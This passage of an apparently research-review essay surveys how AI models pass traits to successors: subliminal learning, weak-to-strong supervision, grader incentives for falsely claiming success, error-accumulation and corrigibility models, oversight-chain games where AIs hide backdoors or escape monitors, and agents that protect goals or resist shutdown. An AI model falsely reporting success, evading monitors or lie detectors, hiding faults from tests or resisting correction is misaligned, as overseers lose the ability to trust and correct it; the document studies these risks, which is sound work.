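### Why shared starting weights matter

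The theorem in *Subliminal Learning* explains why a student copies more than it can see, provided that it starts from the same weights as its teacher. Suppose the teacher's training changed its weights by Δ. Let J be the table of slopes that gives how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from those of the original model by about JΔ. A student that begins as a copy of the original takes a small step to close this difference, and the step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Multiplying the step by Δ, weight by weight, and adding the results gives

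Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, because a square can't be negative. It points partly toward that change unless the change has no effect on the outputs the student copies. This holds for any inputs, including lists of numbers or random noise.

For example, take a network with only two weights. The teacher's training raised the first by 3 and lowered the second by 1. The student is trained to match a single output, equal to the first weight plus twice the second, which rose by 1 in the teacher. This training raises the student's weights in the ratio 1 to 2. The second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the first weight's agreement with the teacher outweighs this, since 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1, which is positive. Training on more outputs would bring the student's change closer to the teacher's.

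If the student starts from different weights, its slopes differ from the teacher's. The result is then no longer a square and could be negative, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) stresses that the theorem covers only a first small step. Real training takes many steps, and the slopes change along the way. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) therefore measured what happens over a whole training run, using a small network that reads handwritten digits.

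In one experiment, a teacher network and a student network started with the same weights. Each had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It had never been shown a digit, but it then read real digits correctly 55% of the time, averaged over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

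The student's steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would improve digit reading, but 78% of them leaned slightly toward it, and these small moves toward the teacher's skill added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed that lean from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This defense works well, but it requires knowing the trait and being able to measure it. A defense that only kept the student close to its starting behavior early in training left accuracy at 49%.

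In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) also derive that, for this kind of network, the number of spare outputs limits how much of a skill can pass, and that random noise transmits the skill better than real images because it activates more of the network. Developers therefore can't assume that data is safe because it is meaningless.

A fault in one skill can also pass from a teacher model to its student through answers about another skill, but how much passes depends on the design of the network. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then had a student copy only the teacher's answers about digits. In a very small, simple network, the student picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion. In a type of network designed for images, it picked up almost none.

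### How closely related the models have to be

The work on small networks suggests that unrelated models should not pick up each other's hidden traits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this is only roughly true of language models. They gave teachers a strong preference for an animal, had them write numbers, and trained students on those numbers, varying how closely the students were related to the teachers. They counted a run as a clear transfer if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students' teachers had no such preference.

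| What teacher and student had in common | Runs with a clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither starting weights nor order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Only a similar vocabulary of tokens (Pythia and OLMo models) | 14% | 2.5 points |

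Sharing starting weights helps transfer a great deal but isn't necessary. Some results were also far from the medians. For example, one student that shared neither starting weights nor text order with its teacher gained 61 points. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after very long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would probably notice.

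These results conflict with the account by Blank and colleagues, who argue that traits don't pass between different models because each represents concepts in its own way. Their evidence is that a direction taken from an OLMo model didn't help predict numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait. But they tested only one pair of model families this way, while Tang and colleagues looked for any transfer across thousands of runs, which makes weak effects much easier to find.

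On-policy distillation, a newer form of distillation, weakens the protection further. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probability for each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that, with this method, teachers did not consistently pass on more of a preference to students made from the same model. In 13 of 30 pairings of different models, the outside teacher passed on more of its preference than a teacher made from the student's own model did.

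Transfer seems to occur because the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear", even where the text never mentions a bear. When the researchers left 43 animal names out of the comparison, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained between two models of different sizes. Much of what passes between unrelated models in this way is therefore fairly visible, and a developer who guessed what to look for could block it.

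The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one tested, up to nearly 18 times its size, but acquired little from any of them. This matters because successors are usually larger than the models that help train them. Teachers that had learned their preference from first-person statements held it more strongly than teachers that had learned it from third-person statements, but passed on less of it. Testing a teacher for a trait is therefore not enough to predict how much of it the student will acquire.

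All of these experiments used mild preferences, mostly for animals, and many used tiny models. They show that the hidden channel exists, but they don't show how much any leading company's model has inherited through it.

### When the grader is weaker than the student

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The main model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People are slow and expensive, so developers also have AIs do the comparing. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against written principles, though the method still relies on an initial round of human feedback.

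The principles are easy to read, but checking how the grader applies them is harder because it makes far more judgments than people can review. If the grader favors long or confident answers, the successor will too. The grader may also be less capable than the model it grades, as an older model usually is.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how well a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, using small models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistaken ones. For comparison, they trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers. They measured how much of the gap between the supervisor's score and the copy's score the student closed. If the supervisor scores 60%, the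 student 70%, and the copy 80%, the student has closed half of the gap.

The stronger models almost always outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two. This is possible because the larger model had already learned much of the material in pretraining, so even flawed labels can be enough to draw out the abilities the task needs.

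The results were worse on chess puzzles when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. They were worst for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where students usually closed only about 10% of the gap. Reward models make these predictions, so weak supervision worked worst on the task most directly involved in alignment.

The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the errors in the labels. Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language questions by rewarding the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. But this method is only safe if the student's confident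 answers are right. The student is probably more accurate than its supervisor on questions of fact, but its confident answer about what people want it to do may be what the supervisor needs to correct.

Later theory supports the main pattern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance and finds that they come mainly from the quality of the supervisor and from what the training rewards. It also concludes that developers should stop training before the student overfits to the weak labels. The success of Anthropic's Claude agents on this problem suggests that methods could improve a lot, at least in small-scale tests where somebody knows the right answers and can measure the gap.

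### Training code, practice tasks and tests

Older models increasingly write the programs that run their successors' training, the practice tasks, and the scripts that score the results. Together, these define what counts as success. If a script gives full marks to a program that prints the expected answer without calculating it, the successor may learn to write programs like that.

A reviewer can find an error in code, unlike a preference hidden in numbers. But the reviewer may be another AI, as it now often is at Anthropic, and if the author and reviewer are copies of one model, they could easily miss the same error.

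*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an AI agent that rewrites both another agent and its own method for improving that agent. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software rejects. To complete these tasks, the improving agent added a lasting instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

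That experiment changed an agent's instructions, which people can read and delete. If the same habit had entered a model's weights through reinforcement learning, nobody could find it by reading the weights, and removing it would require further training.

The tests that decide release can go wrong in a similar way. Pu and colleagues cite work in which a self-improving system's own acceptance score rose while its correctness on an outside check fell. If the system can also revise its criteria, a higher score might only mean that the test has changed. Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of the system's reach and having unrelated models check those tests. Tice and colleagues did something like this when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to validate the questions Claude had written for them.

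### Honesty about failed work

Suppose an older model, A, has the good habit of telling the user when it can't get a program to work. Its developer now uses A to help build a more capable successor, B, and wants B to have the same habit.

The habit could weaken during pretraining. Developers filter text for quality, and a filter may well remove transcripts that end in failure. B would then read many accounts of AIs finishing tasks and few of AIs admitting that they couldn't. The developer could add documents in which an AI is tempted to hide a failure but decides to report it, since that kind of document worked well in *Alignment Pretraining*.

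During distillation, the developer would normally keep only those of A's answers that work, which contain no failures to be honest about. If B starts from the same weights as A, some of the habit may still pass through the hidden channel, possibly in a different form. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, such as a preference for a similar color. B might acquire a tendency to apologize, or to doubt work that is fine, instead of A's honesty. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that experiments with owl-loving teachers can't show whether the student comes to love owls or just to talk about them more. B could likewise mention failure more often without being any more honest about it.

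Even if the developer includes examples of honest failure reports, B may learn the habit too narrowly. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that misalignment spreads more to prompts that share a task with the teacher's bad examples than to prompts that share their subject. If honesty spreads the same way, B might admit that it couldn't fix a bug but still claim to have tested a program when it hadn't.

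Reinforcement learning is probably the most dangerous stage for the habit of falsely claiming success. Suppose A, the older AI, grades the work of B, its successor. A claim of success earns B 1 point if A believes it and loses 1 point if A catches a falsehood, while an honest report of failure earns nothing. If A catches 70% of false claims, a false claim earns −0.4 points on average, so honesty scores higher. If A catches only 40%, a false claim earns +0.2 points on average, and training will push B toward making them. The break-even catch rate is 50%. As B becomes better than A at programming, its failed work looks more convincing, and A's catch rate is likely to fall.

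Giving half a point for honestly reporting failure would help, because A would then need to catch only 25% of false claims. But if the training also penalizes long attempts, B may learn to give up early and collect the half point.

If all the practice tasks can be solved, B never practices admitting that it is stuck. Developers can include tasks they know are impossible. Any claim to have solved one is false, so even a grader much weaker than B can score the answers correctly.

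Finally, A writes the release tests. It will probably test for failures it can recognize, such as a missing file or a program that crashes. B could report all of these honestly and pass, yet overstate its success on work too difficult for A to check. People would most want B to do that difficult work, which might include grading B's own successor.

### Different lineages, different faults

The same channels can carry good traits and bad ones. In the theorem, Δ can be any change to the teacher's weights, so the result holds equally for honesty and deceit. Developers therefore have a good reason to use an unusually trustworthy model as a teacher, but if a teacher has a hidden fault, they may spread that too.

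The hidden channel is strongest between models that start from the same or similar weights, at least when the student learns by imitating the teacher's finished text. It stays fully open when a company makes each version by training the same base model further. Pretraining each generation from new random weights closes much of it, though the older model can still influence its successor through documents, grades and code. Rival companies normally start from different weights, so a hidden fault in one company's models may never spread to another's.

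Whether several AGIs would be safer than one depends partly on how correlated their failures are. Separate lineages should make failures less correlated, but not independent, because companies pretrain on web text that includes writing by one another's chatbots. Many smaller developers also build on the same few open-weight models and could inherit the same fault. Traits can also cross between lineages if a company uses a rival's model as a teacher, especially through on-policy distillation, although this method requires access to the teacher's token probabilities.

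Differences between lineages could be useful in testing. An older model may miss a fault in its successor because it has the same one, while a rival company's model might detect it. But a company has commercial reasons not to let a competitor's system examine its best unreleased model.

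## Whether errors in alignment build up or are corrected over generations

If each generation of AI helps to train and test the next, a small fault early in a lineage could grow, stay the same size or disappear. The outcome depends largely on whether anything corrects later systems toward the aims people intended. Two simple models show how much difference this correction makes, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the corresponding quantities for real AI systems.

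### A chain without repair

Suppose that a system is either aligned or not, and that each aligned system produces an aligned successor with probability p. The chance that the lineage is still aligned after n steps is then pⁿ.

| Chance of success at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Steps until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 |
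| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express the same decay as a "control half life", the time until the chance that people have lost control reaches 50%. It depends on both the size of the risk per generation and how often new generations arrive. With a 1% risk per generation, the half-life is about 35 years if a new generation arrives every six months, but less than six years if one arrives every month.

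The formula assumes that the steps are independent, but they might share a cause of failure. If there is a 1% chance that the training method is flawed, and a sound method never fails, a lineage of any length has a 99% chance of staying aligned. Later steps could also be harder than earlier ones, because the systems are more capable and people understand less of what they do. If the risk of failure rises evenly from 1% at the first step to 10% at the tenth, the chance of passing all ten is 57%, compared with 90% if the risk stays at 1%.

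The formula also assumes that nobody ever repairs a misaligned lineage. Suppose that each aligned generation still has a 1% risk of producing a misaligned successor, but that people have a 10% chance per generation of finding and fixing the problem. The probability that the lineage is aligned then levels off at about 91%, instead of dropping to 37% after 100 generations and continuing to fall. This result holds only if the misaligned system lets people fix it and does nothing irreversible in the meantime. If one misaligned AGI could take control permanently, the original formula applies.

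### Adding repair

Alignment is probably a matter of degree, so a second model treats it as a distance. Let d(t) be how far the aims of generation t are from the intended ones, with positive and negative values for errors in opposite directions. Then

d(t+1) = (1 − k)d(t) + e(t),

where k is the share of the inherited error that people or AIs correct at each step, and e(t) is the new error that the step introduces.

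Suppose the new errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Without correction (k = 0), they partly cancel, but the typical distance from the target still grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 3.2 after ten steps and 10 after a hundred. If each step corrects half of the inherited error (k = 0.5), the typical distance levels off at about 1.15, because the variance V settles where V = 0.25V + 1, which gives 1.33. Correcting half the error at each step is therefore enough to keep a lineage near its target indefinitely, as long as the new errors are random.

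If every step adds the same error b in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, but correction still limits how far they build up. The distance from the target, d, settles where each step's correction, kd, equals the new error, so d = b/k. With b = 1 and k = 0.5, the lineage settles 2 units from its target. If each step corrects only a tenth of the distance, it settles 10 units away.

There is some evidence that real training errors are biased toward making models less safe, whereas random errors should make them safer about as often. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that aligned models can become misaligned when they train repeatedly on their own safe answers. The damage can accumulate from round to round even though the first model doesn't appear unsafe. Pu and colleagues also cite a test in which one pass of fine-tuning on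 harmless examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 more willing to comply with harmful requests. One plausible explanation is that safe behavior comes from a relatively thin layer of training, which further training on almost anything can wear away.

The self-distillation work does not show whether the same thing happens when a developer selects training tasks to improve a skill such as coding. That case matters more because developers build successors to improve on their predecessors.

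### Checking against the wrong thing

The repair model assumes that the checker knows what the intended aims are. Suppose the checker has inherited a fault and its own idea of the right aims is off by c. It will then correct each system toward c:

d(t+1) = d(t) − k(d(t) − c) + e(t).

If new errors are random, the lineage settles around c instead of zero. Stronger correction only brings it to the wrong aims faster. The checker's reports will look excellent, because each system is close to what the checker regards as correct.

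Alternatively, each generation might check its successor against itself. If it removes half of every new difference, errors still accumulate as they would without correction, but at half the size, so the typical distance is 1.6 after ten steps and 5 after a hundred. The lineage drifts without limit, even though every generation can truthfully report that its successor is very similar to it.

Preventing errors from building up requires a reference that stays fixed across generations and that the system being checked can't change. It could be a written specification, a set of test cases that people have judged, or an old model whose behavior they know well. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI's skills evolved together with the evaluator that judged them. Without fixed reference points, one of the evaluator's measures passed almost every case.

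People should be able to change a reference that the AI can't, because they may change their minds about what they want, and an aligned lineage should follow. Pu and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that people have authorized from changes in which the system redefines success for itself.

Even a good reference can become unreliable if developers train models against it. Pu and colleagues cite work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained models using a lie detector and found that in some settings the models learned to evade it. When this happens, the measured error falls even if the actual error does not.

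### A ravine or a balance beam

The most influential argument that AIs would correct errors in their successors is in *Corrigibility*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017). He uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe an AI that helps people find and fix their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control.

An agent normally prefers to build agents that share its preferences, so if those are a distorted version of what people want, it will pass on the distortion. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't know exactly what those are. It needs only a rough understanding of the overseer to know that she would rather be understood better. So a corrigible agent with slightly wrong ideas about people would try to make its successor's ideas more accurate.

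Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning a wide range of starting points from which systems move toward the same acceptable outcome. He compares a lineage of corrigible AIs to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back down to the path, rather than along a balance beam, where any misstep could mean a fall.

The argument doesn't cover an AI that accepts correction only because it shares people's long-term values, since even a slight error in its values would give it a reason to resist. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) discusses whether human values might have a basin of attraction of their own.

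In the repair model, a corrigible AI raises k because it does some of the correcting itself, but it helps only inside the basin. A lineage could leave the basin through one large error, or through a constant bias if the distance settles at a value, b/k, beyond the edge. If the chance of leaving is 1 in 1,000 at each step, the chain formula, now with a much better p, gives a lineage a 90% chance of staying inside for 100 steps. Christiano similarly writes that the basin lets us treat failures as discrete events instead of worrying about every slight change.

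He presents all this as informal, and grants that some small changes to an AI's design would surely still push it off course. He sees the task as building AIs so that the likely changes are harmless. He also acknowledges that an AI has to learn corrigibility, and that this learning could fail in unfamiliar situations, as any other learning could.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, worries that an AI that seems corrigible while less capable than people might reinterpret corrigibility once it is more intelligent. Christiano replies that the AI wouldn't hold corrigibility as a separate principle to reconsider, because corrigibility would shape the way it reasons. He also argues that judging whether a plan would mislead a person is easy compared with devising such a plan, and that an AI should become better at predicting its overseer as it gets smarter. This is a good reason to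 expect a smarter AI to know what its overseer would object to, but a weaker reason to expect it to care about those objections.

### Steering instead of aiming

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), puts more of the correction outside the AI. He compares the problem to sending a rocket to Mars. Spacecraft get there because they measure and correct their course along the way. If engineers only aimed the rocket precisely at launch, turbulence would shift its angle slightly and it would miss by millions of kilometers. The engineers might then wrongly conclude that nobody can ever reach Mars.

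Millidge thinks much of the pessimism about alignment makes the same mistake. He agrees that giving an AI exactly the right values at the start and hoping they survive self-improvement will almost certainly fail. But with regular correction, a developer could start with a model that is only reasonably aligned. He suggests that models such as Claude may already be good enough to start with.

The developer would need "sensors" to detect misalignment, such as behavioral tests and tools for examining a network's internal workings. It would also need "actuators" to change the model, such as further training or direct edits to its internal representations, and a precise definition of the target. Nobody has to understand the whole system, just as a thermostat can control a room's temperature without a model of its air currents. But each actuator has to push the model in the right direction, because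 one that sometimes pushes it the wrong way is worse than none.

Control engineers also have a standard remedy for constant bias, the integral controller, which adds up past deviations and corrects more strongly the longer a deviation lasts. In the earlier example, with b = 1 and k = 0.5, the distance settled at 2. If each step also subtracts a tenth of the sum of earlier distances, the distance peaks at about 1.65 and falls to about 0.2 by the tenth step, on its way to zero. The controller removes only the bias that the sensors detect. If the sensors are off by c, it will bring the lineage to a distance of c instead of zero.

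Late measurements can make correction harmful. Suppose a lineage starts at a distance of 1 from its target, there are no new errors, and each correction removes half of the distance measured three generations earlier. The lineage overshoots to 1.25 on the other side, then to 1.5 on the first side, and the swings keep growing. Millidge proposes pausing after each round of self-improvement until the tests are finished. He expects a mostly aligned AI to accept such pauses. If each round takes weeks or months, people could take part directly.

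The weakest part of the analogy is the sensors. Engineers know where Mars is, and a rocket doesn't behave differently when it is tracked, as an AI might. Millidge notes that developers can inspect all of an AI's code and weights, which is more access than they have to almost any physical system. But Millidge concedes that making full use of this access probably requires big advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

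### The descendants of fish

A comparison with evolution suggests that alignment will be lost anyway. Over hundreds of millions of years, the descendants of our fish ancestors became smarter in small steps. Parents and offspring were always nearly alike, and each generation might have thought its offspring were aligned with it. Yet the descendants now care about religion, national prestige and which words children may hear. Most people don't regret this, but in a lineage of AIs, people would be in the position of the fish. AIs might also change more than animals did, because biology doesn't constrain their design.

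The comparison with fish fits the case in which each generation checks its successor only against itself. No fish compared its offspring with an ancestor from a million years earlier, and none could have corrected a difference. Natural selection pushed in consistent directions, like a bias b with nothing to oppose it. The history of fish therefore shows how far a lineage can go without correction toward a fixed point, but it is not evidence that such correction fails.

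It does show why small differences between neighboring generations are poor evidence of safety, and how long correction would have to continue. Developers can keep old models and test results for comparison, but they would have to go on using them for as long as AIs build AIs, even when doing so is slow or expensive.

How much drift people can tolerate depends on which aims drift, so a single number for distance is not enough to judge it. A successor might develop odd tastes in mathematics or prose and still do what people ask and accept correction. A much smaller drop in its willingness to accept correction could be disastrous, because it would also reduce k for every later generation.

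### Faults that tests can't reach

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that repeated correction will quickly remove the faults people can detect and then stop helping. It compares AI developers to engineers building the first cargo ship of its kind, who can test it only on a lake. They can find and fix leaks there, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. For that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, such as an estimate of the largest stress waves can produce.

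An AGI may have run ten large research projects, redesigned itself several times and thought hard about why it does what it does. A desire that never affected its behavior might begin to matter once it has the means to act on it. Developers have no good theory for predicting when this will happen. The easiest way to fix a visible fault is to train the model on examples of the bad behavior, but this is risky because it may remove the behavior without removing its cause. Developers would then lose the evidence that anything was wrong.

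The repair model can represent this by splitting each error into a part that tests can detect and a part they can't. If the hidden part makes up a tenth of the variance and each step corrects half of the visible part, the visible part settles at a typical distance of about 1.1. The hidden part is smaller at first but keeps accumulating, reaching about 3.2 after 100 steps, even though the tests would show a stable lineage the whole time.

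One reply is that developers could proceed slowly and test at every stage, so that the AI never faces a sudden change in conditions. According to the post, however, an AI more capable than human researchers that had discovered it would rather not be perfectly corrigible could pass the tests if it knew they were tests. A corrigible AI would want to help find its own faults, but it would also be guessing about conditions it had never experienced.

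The post agrees that each fix improves the odds a little but concludes that this approach is almost certain to fail. That conclusion is much harder to accept than the point about hidden faults. The estimate comes from imagining flawed designs that would pass every available test and judging how plausible they are, and the post concedes that someone searching for such flaws may give too much weight to far-fetched ones. The post also says that an AI could help more by inventing a kind of AI that people can engineer properly. An AGI might be able to do that, but people would then have to judge the new design.

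### Chains of overseers

A developer could use nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Engels and colleagues estimated how well this would work by having language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters who defend opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the result.

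The researchers gave each model separate chess-style ratings as overseer and as opponent, and measured how both varied with the model's general rating on the Arena leaderboard. They calculated the chance that a whole chain of oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. That 400-point gap is about five times the gap between Anthropic's and DeepSeek's best models in March 2026.

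| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge can be right half the time by guessing. The figures are also for the best number of steps in each game, so adding steps wouldn't improve them.

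Dividing the work into more steps makes each contest easier for the overseer, but every step has to succeed. Under the formula that Engels and colleagues use, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent, and both sides improve at the same rate. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four, each succeeds 85% of the time and all four succeed 52% of the time. If the overseer has no advantage against an equal, one step across the same gap succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed only 6% of the time. Dividing the work into many small steps therefore helps only if the task already favors the overseer against an equal opponent.

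The models played only single games, so this work calculates the results for chains by multiplying the chances, as in the chain formula. Engels and colleagues note that real steps might depend on one another in ways that make errors worse or milder. Researchers also told the opponents to attack, so the estimates apply to a lineage in which every new system is trying to defeat oversight, which is much worse than a corrigible lineage with occasional faults.

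The games also leave out training. An overseer wins by catching or outarguing its opponent, but winning does not make the opponent trustworthy. Yet the chain assumes that the opponent can then oversee the next system. When AGIs train AGIs, making the new system trustworthy is the hardest part of the problem.

### Twenty rounds of revision

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) followed actual revisions by Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on 189 tasks split equally among programming, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. The model received feedback on each answer and tried again, for up to 20 cycles.

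After each cycle, a Goal Drift Index compared the new answer with the original one. The index gave a weight of 38% to changes in meaning, 29% to changes in the statistical distribution of answers, 21% to changes in format and 12% to changes in vocabulary. The researchers set these weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 using a small set of trial tasks that people had labeled for drift. The framework also checked whether answers broke explicit rules, such as a ban on making things up.

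| Tasks | Quality score, first to last | Average drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Drift rose early and leveled off after three to five cycles, as the repair model predicts. Truthfulness improved least, and all of the violations were of truthfulness, more than half of them fabrications. That fits the worry that errors build up most where checking is hardest, since false statements can sound reasonable and are harder to check than programs, which can be tested.

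The low average drift is weaker evidence than it looks, because the framework stops a task when drift exceeds the threshold, which helps keep the average below it. Sahoo and colleagues also didn't run the same tasks without their safeguards, so the results don't show how much the safeguards helped. The paper gives the share of tasks that reached a stable answer as 27.5% in one place and about 91% in others.

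A more basic problem is that the index measures changes in text, so a model that replaces a wrong solution with a correct one counts as having drifted, while one that keeps giving the same subtly dishonest answer does not. Comparing each cycle with the original model instead of the previous cycle prevents slow drift from going unnoticed, but Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index can miss misalignment already present in the original model.

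They also derive a limit for drift that has the same form as b/k, assuming that each cycle passes on less than all of the earlier drift. The main question is whether that assumption holds for AGIs training AGIs, and this experiment can't settle it. The model revised its own answers in response to prompts. It didn't train a successor, and it couldn't change the index or the rules.

Some experiments retrain a model over several rounds. In each round of Pu and colleagues' method, ReSI, only versions that still follow instructions and help with harmless requests about as well as the initial model are eligible, and the method picks the one with the largest gain in safety. This corrects the model's weights using the initial model as a fixed reference. The four models tested each went through one to three accepted rounds.

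## Whether an AI would want, and could trust, a successor that shares its goals

An AI that has goals may want its successors to share them, but it might not know how to achieve this or how to tell whether it had succeeded.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Suppose an AI's only goal is to cure malaria, and it gets the chance to change that goal to composing music. Judged by its current goal, the change would be a mistake, because the AI would then write songs instead of working on a cure. It would have this reason to refuse even if it felt no attachment to its goal. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals for this reason.

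*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts this argument into mathematical form and finds that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. Older models of rational choice couldn't address the question because they treat an agent as acting on its environment from outside (Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, 2019). A real AI runs on computers that it may be able to alter.

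In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the utility function (a rule that scores outcomes from 0 to 1) that it will use from the next step on. It adds up its expected future scores, multiplying each by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so that later scores count for less. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The agent in this model rewrites itself, but it would face much the same choice if it built a separate successor.

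In one example, an AI plays chess by typing its moves and is rewarded for winning. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future. A hedonistic agent scores each outcome with whatever utility function it will have at the time. An ignorant agent scores outcomes with its present function, but assumes that no change it makes will affect how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts how it would act after the change.

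Suppose that the AI scores 0.6 per step on average when it plays to win, and that it would score only 0.1, by its present standard, if it stopped caring about the game. With γ at 0.9, the three agents would compare these totals:

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
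| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

After changing its goal, the hedonistic agent has nothing left to achieve, except perhaps to stop anybody from changing it back. Everitt and colleagues worry that such an agent would care only about surviving and could be hard to shut down. The ignorant agent has no reason to change its goal or to avoid changing it, so it might damage itself by accident.

Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. If it starts out acting optimally, every later version of it will also act optimally by its original standard. It can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to compute faster. Bill Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues dropped this condition, so their theorem also covers an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily.

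The theorem assumes that the agent knows what every change to itself would do, and that its goals take the form of a single utility function. A trained network's goals may not take that form. The network may also fall between the three types, foreseeing some of the ways training would change it but not others.

A realistic agent can still be unsafe. It will protect a badly specified goal as firmly as a good one, and it will resist designers who try to correct it. If the designers intended its utility function to change as it learned more about what people want, it would prefer to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It might also hack the chess program to report wins it hadn't earned, because that changes what the agent sees but not its goal.

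### When an agent is only nearly rational

Everitt and colleagues' agent never makes a mistake. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens to an agent that sometimes settles for an action slightly worse than the best one. If it never gives up more than ε in value by its own reckoning, then after t steps in which it can modify itself, the most it can lose is roughly

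min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the start to 1.9 by step 51 and 10 by step 67, which is the most the agent could ever have gained.

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At this discount factor, a loss 50 steps away counts for about 1/194 of its size. The agent may therefore accept a change to itself that leads to a loss of 1.9 by then, because it currently counts that loss as only 0.01. The more heavily it discounts the future, the faster it can deteriorate.

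An agent with slightly wrong information does much better, provided it always takes the action it believes is best. If its utility function is off by at most ε = 0.01 at every step and its discount factor γ is 0.9, it can lose about 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2, however long it runs. Errors in its beliefs about the world or in its discount factor also cause losses that don't grow over time. The agent never makes a change that looks worse to it, so it keeps its slightly wrong goals unchanged.

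These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this much. But their result undermines the hope that a nearly rational AI would automatically keep its goals nearly intact. To keep them intact, it would have to be far more careful about changing itself than about ordinary decisions, or let somebody else correct it.

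### The Löbian obstacle

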